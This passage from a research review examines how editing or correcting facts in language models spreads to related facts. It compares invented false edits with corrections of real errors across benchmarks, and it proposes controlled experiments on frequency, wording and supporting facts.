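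For each test, the researchers taught a model one false fact, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, by LoRA fine-tuning on 650 question-and-answer pairs. Of these, 150 stated the false fact, and the rest were meant to preserve other knowledge. The researchers then retested the model on facts it had previously answered correctly, from one to five links away from the false one. The four models now got between 21% and 52% of these facts wrong, and each was more likely to err on facts with popular answers than on facts with rare ones.

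Updates about something else therefore did more damage to popular facts. This differs from the earlier results on popular subjects, where edits to the facts themselves were less successful. One possible explanation is that a model can often guess a popular answer correctly. If it answers "the United States" whenever it is unsure where a company is based, it will often be right without having stored the fact, and a small disturbance could change the guess. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that popular facts share internal pathways with many others. As evidence, they found that updating popular facts changed the model's attention more on directly linked questions, though not consistently on more distant ones.

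The paper's other main claim, that updating a popular fact also causes more errors in other facts than updating a rare one, has weaker support. The pattern was clearest in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and noisier in the other models. But in a later test on that model, with ten updates of each kind, more of the checked facts became wrong after updates to rare facts (85.1%) than after updates to popular ones (80.5%).

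It is also unclear how much of the damage spread through connections between facts. In that later test, 94% of facts one link away became wrong, and so did 75% of facts five links away. If errors mainly spread from fact to fact, the rate should fall more steeply with distance. A simpler explanation is that the training disturbed the model broadly, and facts with popular answers were more sensitive to it.

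Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by also training the model to keep its original predictions on a small set of other facts. Without this protection, an average of 79.8% of the checked facts became wrong. Protecting randomly chosen facts lowered the figure to 74.7%, and protecting popular ones lowered it to 68.0%.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they defined success differently. Mehri and Schütze wanted the new pattern to spread, so a model that extended it to Munich scored well. Takahashi and colleagues connected their entities at random, so nothing followed from an edit and any change elsewhere counted as damage. Zhang and colleagues installed falsehoods, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly drawing a conclusion from one, though the same kind of inference would be welcome after a true correction.

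This can't account for all the harm, because rings unrelated to the edit lost as much accuracy as the edited ring, and no edit to one ring implies anything about the others. Correcting a false fact evidently doesn't protect the surrounding facts either. When Nishi and colleagues corrected facts that their model had learned wrongly, its recall fell by about 22 points on average and its accuracy on combined relations by about 30. The average may hide large differences, since some of the corrected models kept their ring almost intact and remained accurate.

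Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both wanted and unwanted changes to other facts after the same edits. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of the facts that the model had known and should have kept became wrong. Propagation was better when the model held the edited fact moderately close to the facts that should change with it, though very close facts sometimes did worse if they needed different answers. When the facts to be kept lay close together, damage was higher and propagation was hardly better.

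They give a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see with two facts. Suppose that an edited matrix M has to turn key k₁ into value v₁ and key k₂ into value v₂. Subtracting one requirement from the other gives M(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂, so

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖M‖ × ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

where ‖M‖ is the most that M can lengthen any vector. If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values have to be 5 apart, M must be able to lengthen some vectors at least fifty times. That makes it likely to disturb other facts whose keys differ in the same direction. If both facts need nearly the same value, no such stretching is necessary.

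Close organisation of related facts should therefore help a correction when those facts need the same change, and hinder it when they need to stay as they are or change differently. Aliases and rewordings need the same change, and in RippleEdits, edits carried over to aliases better than to any other consequence. Most other facts about a subject should not change in that way. For example, a correction to Australia's capital should leave its currency, language and largest city alone, and Takahashi and colleagues found that these kinds of facts were most at risk.

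How well an edit reaches related facts without damaging others also depends on the method. On RippleEdits, PropMEND improved propagation without reducing accuracy on facts that should stay the same. But in the tests with invented people and companies, that accuracy fell by 2.5 to 6.9 points when the real-world entities, the relations or both were new to the hypernetwork. Huang and colleagues designed a method that chooses the new values for related facts together and makes smaller changes where facts to be kept lie close by. If the chosen values no longer produce the right answers, it cancels the edit, which leaves the error in place. The method improved both propagation and preservation on RippleEdits by at least 7%.

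## Whether findings from invented edits apply to real errors

CounterFact, the benchmark behind many of the results so far, replaces true answers with false ones. According to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), almost all evaluations of model editing do the same. A developer correcting an error replaces a false answer with a true one, so neighbouring facts that conflict with an invented edit may support the correction, as in the earlier example of Parliament House.

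### Which answer the neighbouring facts favour

Suppose one model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, and researchers edit it to answer Sydney. A second model wrongly answers Sydney, and a developer edits it to answer Canberra. Both models encode the same facts about the two cities.

| Neighbouring fact | Answer it favours | Invented edit (to Sydney) | Real correction (to Canberra) |
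|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament House is in Canberra | Canberra | Opposes | Supports |
| Most foreign embassies are in Canberra | Canberra | Opposes | Supports |
| Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927 | Canberra | Opposes | Supports |
| Sydney is Australia's largest city | Sydney, weakly | Supports | Opposes |

Suppose also that an answer's lead is the sum of a direct part, from what the model has stored about the capital itself, and a part from neighbouring facts, which add 2 points in Canberra's favour. If the direct part favours Canberra by 1 point in the first model and Sydney by 5 in the second, each model's answer leads by 3 points, so the two look equally confident. An edit that shifts the lead by 6 points towards the other city reverses both answers, and each new answer leads by 3. Suppose a user then puts a passage about the Australian parliament before the question,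 which doubles the neighbouring facts' contribution to 4. The lead of the first model's invented answer, Sydney, falls to 1, while the lead of the second model's corrected answer, Canberra, rises to 5.

If neighbouring facts work like this, real corrections are less likely to revert after related passages than Ma and colleagues' results suggest. But a model that answers in one step may not use those facts, and then the direction of the edit would matter less.

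Errors caused by outdated facts are more like invented edits. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist when the answer should be Jakub Pachocki. As in the earlier election example, the neighbouring facts probably favour the old answer, so invented edits may be a reasonable guide to correcting errors of this kind.

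### What a model should believe after an edit

To test whether an edit has spread correctly, researchers have to know what else the model should now believe. Hase and colleagues argue that this is often unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Similarly, the edit that makes Sydney the capital doesn't determine whether Parliament House is now in Sydney or the parliament meets outside the capital.

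A true correction avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can look up its consequences. Some uncertainty remains because how much a correction should change a model's other beliefs depends on what else it believes. For example, learning that someone trained at a school of architecture makes it more likely that the person is an architect, but two rational people with different background beliefs can disagree about how much more likely.

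Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata in which some facts made others more likely, and trained a language model on sentences about it. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate exactly how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these values. This is stronger evidence that edits propagate poorly to related facts than results from a test whose expected answers are debatable, but it comes from a small model trained from scratch.

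They also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to correct. It may have learned to imitate many authors, including some who think Sydney is Australia's capital and others who know it isn't. An edit could then change the model's answer only in text that resembles one group's writing. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence, which a person would use to decide how far to revise related beliefs.

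### How firmly models hold their mistakes

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) compared real errors with correct answers in small models, with about 100 million parameters, trained to answer factual questions. On one dataset, zsRE, two wordings of a question produced the same answer 91.8% of the time when the model was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. On another, built from Wikidata, the figures were 37.2% and 24.6%. Errors were therefore typically less consistent across wordings than correct answers, which are what invented edits overwrite.

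Wrong answers were also more likely to change by accident. After an update to some other fact, the models kept about 96% of their correct zsRE answers but only 75% of their wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers that changed became different wrong answers.

Updates that installed the correct answer succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 97.4% for updates that installed an alternative from the model's own list of likely answers. The 2024 paper cites this study as showing that falsehoods are easier to inject than mistakes are to correct. A narrower reading seems safer, because the alternatives had the advantage of already being likely answers. CounterFact's false answers lack that advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that a CounterFact edit is easier than a correction.

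The same study gives some direct support to the view that robustness helps. In the Wikidata set, Hase and colleagues compared errors where the model had given the same wrong answer under every wording with errors where its answers had varied completely. After correction, the answers agreed across wordings 90.1% of the time for the stable errors and 77.1% for the unstable ones. On zsRE, agreement was high after correction, whatever it had been before. The editor in these tests was a network trained to make its changes carry over to paraphrases, so a method such as ROME might not show the same pattern.

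### Editing verified mistakes

Many editing datasets include questions that the model can already answer. Before any editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37% of the questions in zsRE and 61% of those in WikiBio. Huang and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench from mistakes they had confirmed. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, covering 26 topics, and dropped those with more than one possible object. They turned the rest into questions and kept the ones that each model got wrong. This left between 12,619 and 14,366 errors for each of three models, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model.

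They scored seven correction methods on five measures:

- efficacy, on the question the model had originally got wrong
- generalisation, on rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions
- portability, their term for propagation, on questions of up to six steps
- locality, or specificity, on other facts about the same subject
- robustness, on whether the model stood by the new answer over ten rounds of challenge.

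GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate memory without changing the model's weights, had the highest efficacy. Stating the fact in the prompt ranked second, followed by LoRA, ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning a single layer. FT-M, the better of the two fine-tuning methods, scored almost 100% on three older datasets but only about 60% here on two of the three models.

High efficacy didn't come with high scores on the other measures. GRACE generalised worse than the unedited model, and stating the fact in the prompt was the only method that improved generalisation by more than a little. On multi-step questions, most methods did worse than no edit. If neighbouring facts support true corrections, that support wasn't enough to make the corrections generalise.

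The challenge test was more encouraging. In Llama 3 and Mistral, scores for corrections made with ROME and MEMIT barely changed over all ten rounds. In Llama 2, every method's score dropped sharply, as it had when Ma and colleagues questioned false edits in a Llama model. The difference may therefore depend on the model rather than on whether the new answer is true. The scoring also counted "Yes" replies, which would favour a model that tends to agree.

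### Natural questions and free answers

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. Six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors in Llama 2, whereas earlier work had reported success rates of around 96%.

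Most of the gap came from scoring. Editing studies often use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts the next one. If a model gets each token of a three-token answer right 80% of the time given the correct preceding ones, it scores 80% under teacher forcing but would get the whole answer right only 51% of the time when writing freely. Editing studies also tend to cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so anything the model would write after that isn't scored.

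Yang and colleagues instead put instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the result. The table compares the two kinds of scoring for four methods on Llama 2 and gives each method's overall efficacy rank among the seven Huang and colleagues tested.

| Method | CounterFact, usual scoring | CounterFact, free answers | QAEdit, free answers | Rank on HalluEditBench |
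|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1 |
| ROME | 99.6% | 83.6% | 58.5% | 4 |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 79.7% | 55.2% | 5 |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 86.7% | 61.1% | 6 |

The usual CounterFact scores hardly distinguish the methods, and the two tests on real errors rank them in nearly opposite orders. The clearest case is GRACE, which applies an edit based on how similar a question is to the one used for the edit. It therefore does well when the two questions are identical and badly when instructions precede the question. This dependence on method and test is what we would expect if the way a fact is stored tells us little about correcting it.

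Many of the failures also had nothing to do with the old answer. In a separate experiment on Llama 3 without instructions, ROME scored 95.4% when Yang and colleagues cut the output at the right length and 47.8% when they let the model continue. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating the name. Others started correctly, then added something false. These failures show that the edit damaged how the model generates text, and counting them as resistance to correction would overstate how entrenched errors are.

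When models answered freely, the invented CounterFact edits succeeded more often than the real corrections in QAEdit, which seems to contradict the idea that true corrections have an advantage. The difference nearly disappeared on reworded questions, where ROME's score fell from 83.6% to 42.0% on CounterFact but only from 58.5% to 41.1% on QAEdit. Supportive neighbouring facts would produce this smaller drop for real corrections, but the datasets also differ in other ways. CounterFact's answers are mostly short, and its rewordings often follow a sentence of unrelated text. Separating these influences would require editing the same facts in both directions.

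### Three kinds of mistake

A benchmark of real errors still mixes mistakes that may need different repairs. In a recall error, the model has stored the right answer but doesn't produce it. In a knowledge gap, it has stored no answer and guesses. In a learned falsehood, it repeats a false claim that appeared in many training documents. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that different models make mistakes on different questions, so a list of one model's mistakes is a poor test set for another.

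Recall errors appear to be common in large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model also usually answered four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might say where Oasis played its first show but not which band played its first show at that club.

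GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In the smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A model can therefore encode a fact that is rare in its training data, so a fact's frequency is limited evidence of whether an error comes from missing knowledge.

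The test could overstate how much a model has stored, because a passage of about 100 words gives many clues. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a model could guess from those clues. They chose facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data, so gaps in what models store may be more common on obscure subjects.

### When the right answer is hidden

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that doesn't reach the output. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as

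K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

The score can come from the probability that the model gives each answer, or from a linear probe that reads its internal vectors. If the probe gives a higher K than the probabilities do, the model has hidden knowledge.

One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly, for a K of 1. By the log-odds measure used earlier, "BMW" led "Volvo" by about 4.1, so the error looks firmly held even though the model had information that pointed to the right answer.

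Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe detected on average 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on outputs. The gap ranged from 14% in Llama 3 to 57% in Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But recognising a right answer in a list is easier than producing it, and the probe's success doesn't show that an editor could make the model use the same information.

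*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes a simpler sign of hidden knowledge. A model may name Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving Olympia a high score. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions but placed it among its top five for 57.9%. Some of the top-five answers could be lucky, since a model that lists a state's well-known cities will often include the capital.

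Confidence doesn't distinguish the kinds of error. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors made despite knowledge were more consistent across prompts than other errors, so they are robust in both confidence and consistency. Methods for reducing errors often worked well on average but did much worse on these cases, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) likewise reports that existing methods had limited effect on confident errors. Many such methods rely on uncertainty to detect errors, so they would miss confident ones. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an edit would work.

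Once people see the right answer, they correct confident errors more readily than hesitant ones. Butterfield and Metcalfe reported this hypercorrection effect in 2001 and studied it further in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (2006). Participants were worse at detecting a tone while reading feedback on confident errors, which suggests that surprise had drawn their attention to the feedback. In other experiments, people were more likely to find the right answer on a second guess after a confident error, so they may have partly known it already. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) reports that confident errors were also more likely than hesitant ones to reappear a week later. These findings suggest hypotheses for language models, such as that strong errors are easy to correct at first but prone to return, but they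 aren't evidence about models.

### What each view predicts

None of these studies compared the results of editing recall errors, knowledge gaps and learned falsehoods. The table lists what each view implies, though few authors state these predictions themselves.

| Kind of error | Robustness eases correction | Robustness entrenches errors | Storage tells little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall error | Easy, because the right answer already has a place in the model | Easy, unless the wrong answer is also strong | No easier or harder than the others with the same method and data |
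| Knowledge gap | Hardest, because the guesses may vary and share no location | Easiest, because there is little to displace | The same |
| Learned falsehood | Easiest if the model gives it under every wording | Hardest, because it is confident and has support elsewhere | The same |

The first two views differ most on learned falsehoods and gaps. They largely coincide on recall errors, because the arguments about organisation and about competition between answers both imply that a stored right answer should help a correction. If most of a large model's factual errors are recall errors, as the results of Calderon and colleagues suggest, the dispute matters less for ordinary mistakes than for popular myths and outdated facts. Researchers also have the least evidence about these myths and outdated facts, because they seldom know which documents taught a model a particular falsehood.

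For recall errors, whether the model has stored the right answer predicts which remedies will work, contrary to the view that storage tells little. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. In the earlier experiments by Simhi and colleagues, steering also worked better when the model had the knowledge. But reasoning and steering leave the weights unchanged, so this evidence doesn't show that recall errors are easier to correct by editing or fine-tuning.

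## Experiments that would separate the accounts

Existing studies can't settle which view is right, because facts that are robust in one sense tend to be robust in others too. Popular facts appear often in training text, in many wordings and next to many related facts, and models usually produce them with high confidence. A researcher who finds that popular facts are hard to correct can't tell which of these properties is responsible.

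### Why the causes are hard to pull apart

Frequency and confidence often rise together, even for wrong answers. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of a question and the model's wrong answer. For questions about films and songs, models were more confident in wrong answers that appeared with the subject in more articles. The rank correlations were 0.14 to 0.66 after controls for how well known the subject and the answer were. For basketball players' birthplaces the link disappeared, probably because players and cities rarely appear together.

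Frequency is also correlated with varied wording, as in the biographies that Krishnan and colleagues repeated, and with the linear organisation that Merullo and colleagues measured. Ma and colleagues grouped facts separately by page views, links and co-occurrence, so edits to a subject in the top group for links could be fragile because of its page views. *LMEnt* adds that the effect of frequency may depend on when a fact first appears in training and which names the text uses in stating it.

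Another problem is that the more strongly a model holds the old answer, the less probable the new one tends to be. If the model's probability for the old answer rises from 50% to 99%, the probability left for all other answers falls from 50% to 1%, so the average alternative becomes 50 times less likely.

Popular and obscure subjects produce different kinds of error, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing learned mistakes with guesses. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), errors based on something the model had learned about the subject made up 1% of answers for the least viewed subjects and 14% for the most viewed. Other errors made up 94% and 34%. Learned associations therefore accounted for about 1% of the errors on obscure subjects and 29% of those on popular ones.

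Statistical controls help only if the data contain enough exceptions, such as frequent facts that always appear in the same words. Researchers who write the training text themselves can create those exceptions.

### The nearest existing experiment

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) introduces a framework that generates all of a model's training data. Each fact is three codes, so (125, 2, 48) means relation 2 of subject 125 has the value 48. Each token has only one role (subject, relation, object or grammar), which prevents accidental overlaps such as "Washington" the person and the city. In the basic dataset, 120,000 subjects each had six relations, with 400 possible objects per relation. A six-layer model with 31 million parameters was trained on each fact 460 times and recalled 95.4% of them.

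Iofinova and Alistarh then changed one fact, ten facts in the same way, or ten facts in different ways. They also tried to make the model "forget" a relation by giving every subject the same object. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at several ranks (the rank limits how complex the weight changes can be) and used ROME for single facts. The fine-tuning data mixed the new facts with old ones that should stay the same.

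LoRA at rank 32 was enough for one edit or ten identical ones and did little damage to other facts. ROME failed on about 5% of single edits. Ten different edits needed a LoRA rank of at least 64, and higher ranks did more damage. Forgetting a relation did the most damage. Training on 5% of the relation's facts changed nearly all of them, but accuracy on the rest of the model's knowledge fell to 70–80%.

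Two further datasets tested whether edits reach facts that depend on the edited one. In the first, one relation completely determined another. ROME changed the edited fact every time but the dependent fact only 90% of the time. When full fine-tuning made the model forget the determining relation, the model retained almost all of the dependent one.

The other dataset contained chains such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer in the model almost never changed where the model said she lived. The training data had also stated her home directly, and the model seems to have memorised these facts instead of deriving them, since it could store only about 80,000 subjects at similar accuracy. This looks like entrenchment through a second copy, though Iofinova and Alistarh didn't train a comparison model without the direct statements.

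The choice of layers mattered less than one might expect. Fine-tuning only the attention or only the MLP part of one layer could change one fact or ten. For a single edit, training fewer layers generally did less damage. For ten edits, including the last layer and the MLP part of the first helped. ROME worked best on the first layer, which a version of causal tracing also identified as important. But tracing poorly predicted which layers were best to fine-tune, since changing the last layers preserved the most accuracy, and this mismatch supports the third view.

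These experiments do not settle the main question because every fact appeared equally often and in the same simple grammar. But the framework generates facts and sentences separately, so researchers could vary both the frequency of facts and the grammar.

### A factorial experiment

Researchers could invent several thousand countries and write down the true facts about each. The training text would follow this list except for 1,600 wrong capitals. For example, the capital of Velmora might be Ostren on the list, while the text always gives Pelmar. The researchers would assign these errors at random to eight groups of 200, one for each combination of three choices:

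- the text states the error 100 times or 1,000 times
- it uses 5 wordings or 50
- related facts, such as where parliament meets, point to the wrong capital or to no particular city.

Every group would have the same number of sentences about related facts, and the statements of each error would be spread evenly over training. Existing testbeds such as *LMEnt* and the invented biographies would need changes first. In the biographies, for instance, Allen-Zhu and Li word each exposure differently, so the number of wordings increases with the number of exposures.

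Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied how many of ten sentence templates each artificial fact appeared in, while keeping its total number of appearances roughly constant. Models often couldn't recall a fact in a new template if they had seen it in only one or two, and they took longer to learn facts seen in many. Training should therefore continue until the model has learned all eight groups. Researchers should also test only rewordings that produced the wrong capital before the correction. Otherwise they might mistake a question the model could never answer for an error that resists correction.

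Agreement between errors also appears to matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the right solution 59% of the probability shared by the right solution and all possible wrong ones. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%, so the model did not favour the right solution.

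The true capital would never appear with its country in training, so the researchers could choose it afterwards. They could match the new answers by picking cities to which the model gives about the same probability, say 0.01%. This would also make the old answers' leads over the new ones nearly equal, since an old answer's own probability changes its lead only slightly. If frequent errors were still much harder to correct, something other than the initial lead, such as backup routes, would have to be the cause. A second run without matching would show how much the lead adds to the difficulty.

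**Making the corrections.** Each correction would start from a fresh copy of the model and continue until the true capital had a 90% probability on the exact prompt. The researchers would record the number of steps for fine-tuning, the size of the weight change for ROME, and the number of times the prompt had to state the fact for prompting. The new answer should have to beat every other city, because beating only the old answer is too easy. In Krestnikov's experiments, a model that gave 50% to the right solution and 12.5% to each of four wrong ones would win every pairwise comparison without preferring the truth, since the wrong solutions together would be just as likely.

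New wordings would test generalisation, and two-step questions would test propagation. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) scored propagation only where the direct edit had worked and the model had answered the two-step question correctly beforehand. This rule is sensible, but it can hide entrenchment. If direct edits worked on 95% of rare errors but only 50% of frequent ones, the comparison would leave out the most stubborn half of the frequent errors. Researchers should also report the failed edits.

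Niu's results also suggest a possible floor effect. In ordinary small transformers, every direct edit worked, but at most 3% of the two-step answers changed to match. In models with a shared memory that later layers reread, 71% to 96% did. If the experiment used only ordinary transformers, propagation could be close to zero in all eight groups, which would look like support for the third view. Adding a second set of models with a shared memory would guard against this.

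Tests of specificity need a control for the effects of extra training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on false capitals, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.4 points. A copy trained on the same number of true statements lost 4.1 points, so nearly all the damage came from the extra training. Correcting the false capitals restored the models' direct answers but not their decisions in a guessing game that depended on those answers. Tests of whether a correction propagates should therefore include tasks that use the capital without asking for it.

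To measure reversion, the researchers would continue training on text about other countries and count how often Pelmar returned. They would do the same for facts the model had always gotten right, since further training can erase those too.

### What each view predicts for the eight groups

The table gives the expected difficulty of making a correction that lasts and also works on rewordings. It extends arguments that researchers have usually made about only one or two senses of robustness.

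| Times seen | Wordings | Related facts | Robustness eases correction | Robustness entrenches errors | Storage tells little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Neutral | Hard | Easiest | No difference |
| 100 | 5 | Support the error | Medium | Fairly easy | No difference |
| 100 | 50 | Neutral | Medium | Fairly easy | No difference |
| 100 | 50 | Support the error | Easy | Fairly hard | No difference |
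| 1,000 | 5 | Neutral | Hard | Fairly easy | No difference |
| 1,000 | 5 | Support the error | Medium | Fairly hard | No difference |
| 1,000 | 50 | Neutral | Medium | Fairly hard | No difference |
| 1,000 | 50 | Support the error | Easy | Hardest | No difference |

The first view depends on stability and organisation, so it predicts that the number of exposures makes no difference. The second view predicts that anything that reinforces the error makes it harder to correct. The third view predicts large differences between fine-tuning, ROME and prompting. The results could also differ by measure. For example, varied wording might help a correction generalise, while frequent exposure might make the old answer more likely to return.

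An example with invented numbers shows why the balanced groups matter. Suppose that frequency lowers the share of corrections that carry over to rewordings by 20 percentage points, and compact organisation raises it by 25. Suppose also that in ordinary training data, 10% of rare errors and 90% of frequent ones are compactly organised.

| | Not compact | Compact | Average in ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
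| Rare errors | 60% | 85% | 62.5% |
| Frequent errors | 40% | 65% | 62.5% |

Researchers who compared only the averages would conclude that frequency makes no difference, although both effects are large. With equal numbers of compact and non-compact errors, the averages would instead be 72.5% for rare errors and 52.5% for frequent ones. Researchers can't set compactness directly, but they could measure it before the correction with a linear probe, as Mehri and Schütze did, and then compare errors with similar scores.

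### Equal confidence, different numbers of routes

In a second experiment, researchers could collect wrong answers that an existing model gives with nearly the same probability, say 90% to 95%, and use the search by Hochman and colleagues to count the sets of layers that can produce each one. The search has only been applied to correct answers, but it should work for errors because it checks only whether the output stays the same. It found no alternative set of layers for nearly a fifth of correct answers, so there would probably be enough errors with few known sets to make a comparison.

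The original search looks for only two paths per fact. Repeating it with different end layers would probably find more. Researchers should count two paths as separate only if they share few layers. They should also compare errors within the same relation, since different relations tend to use different layers. As before, they should match the new answers for probability.

They would then edit every error with the same method until the new answer led by the same margin on the exact prompt. If redundancy entrenches errors, those with more routes should revert more often after the model reads a related passage or is trained further. If storage has little bearing on correction, the number of routes shouldn't matter. The first view makes no clear prediction, although Chen and colleagues' finding that duplicate neurons help models learn suggests that extra routes could make correction easier. If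 ROME and MEMIT only suppress the other routes, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* proposes, the number of routes might affect only how often errors revert.

To check whether models use the alternative paths, the researchers could take cases where the old answer returned and replace the subject's vectors in the layers that only the alternative path uses. If this restored the new answer, that path probably caused the reversion.

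### What small models leave open

Experiments on small models can show that frequency, wording or supporting facts affect correction, but the size of an effect may not carry over to large models. When Tian and Rizoiu trained three Qwen models on false capitals, the rate of choosing the false capital in the guessing game rose by 14.4 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model but only 3.1 points in the 3-billion-parameter model. Krestnikov found no preference for right answers over random errors in models below 86 million parameters, partly because the measure is biased against small models.

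Artificial data also leaves out much of what might make real errors hard to correct. Real names share tokens, and real facts are connected in far more varied ways than facts in a table or a ring. Iofinova and Alistarh filled their models almost to capacity, whereas a larger model might have room to store a correction without disturbing other facts. A model trained only on simple statements can't weigh evidence or respond to a user's doubts, so it can't be used to test whether a correction would hold up if a user argued against it.

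Continued training of an existing language model would be a useful intermediate step. *Layer of Truth* (2025) does this, varying the proportion of false statements about each fact from 10% to 100%. But the model learns these errors late, and Chew and colleagues found that models lose recently added knowledge much faster than knowledge from pre-training. An error added this way could therefore be easier to correct than one learned during pre-training, even if the model states both with the same confidence.
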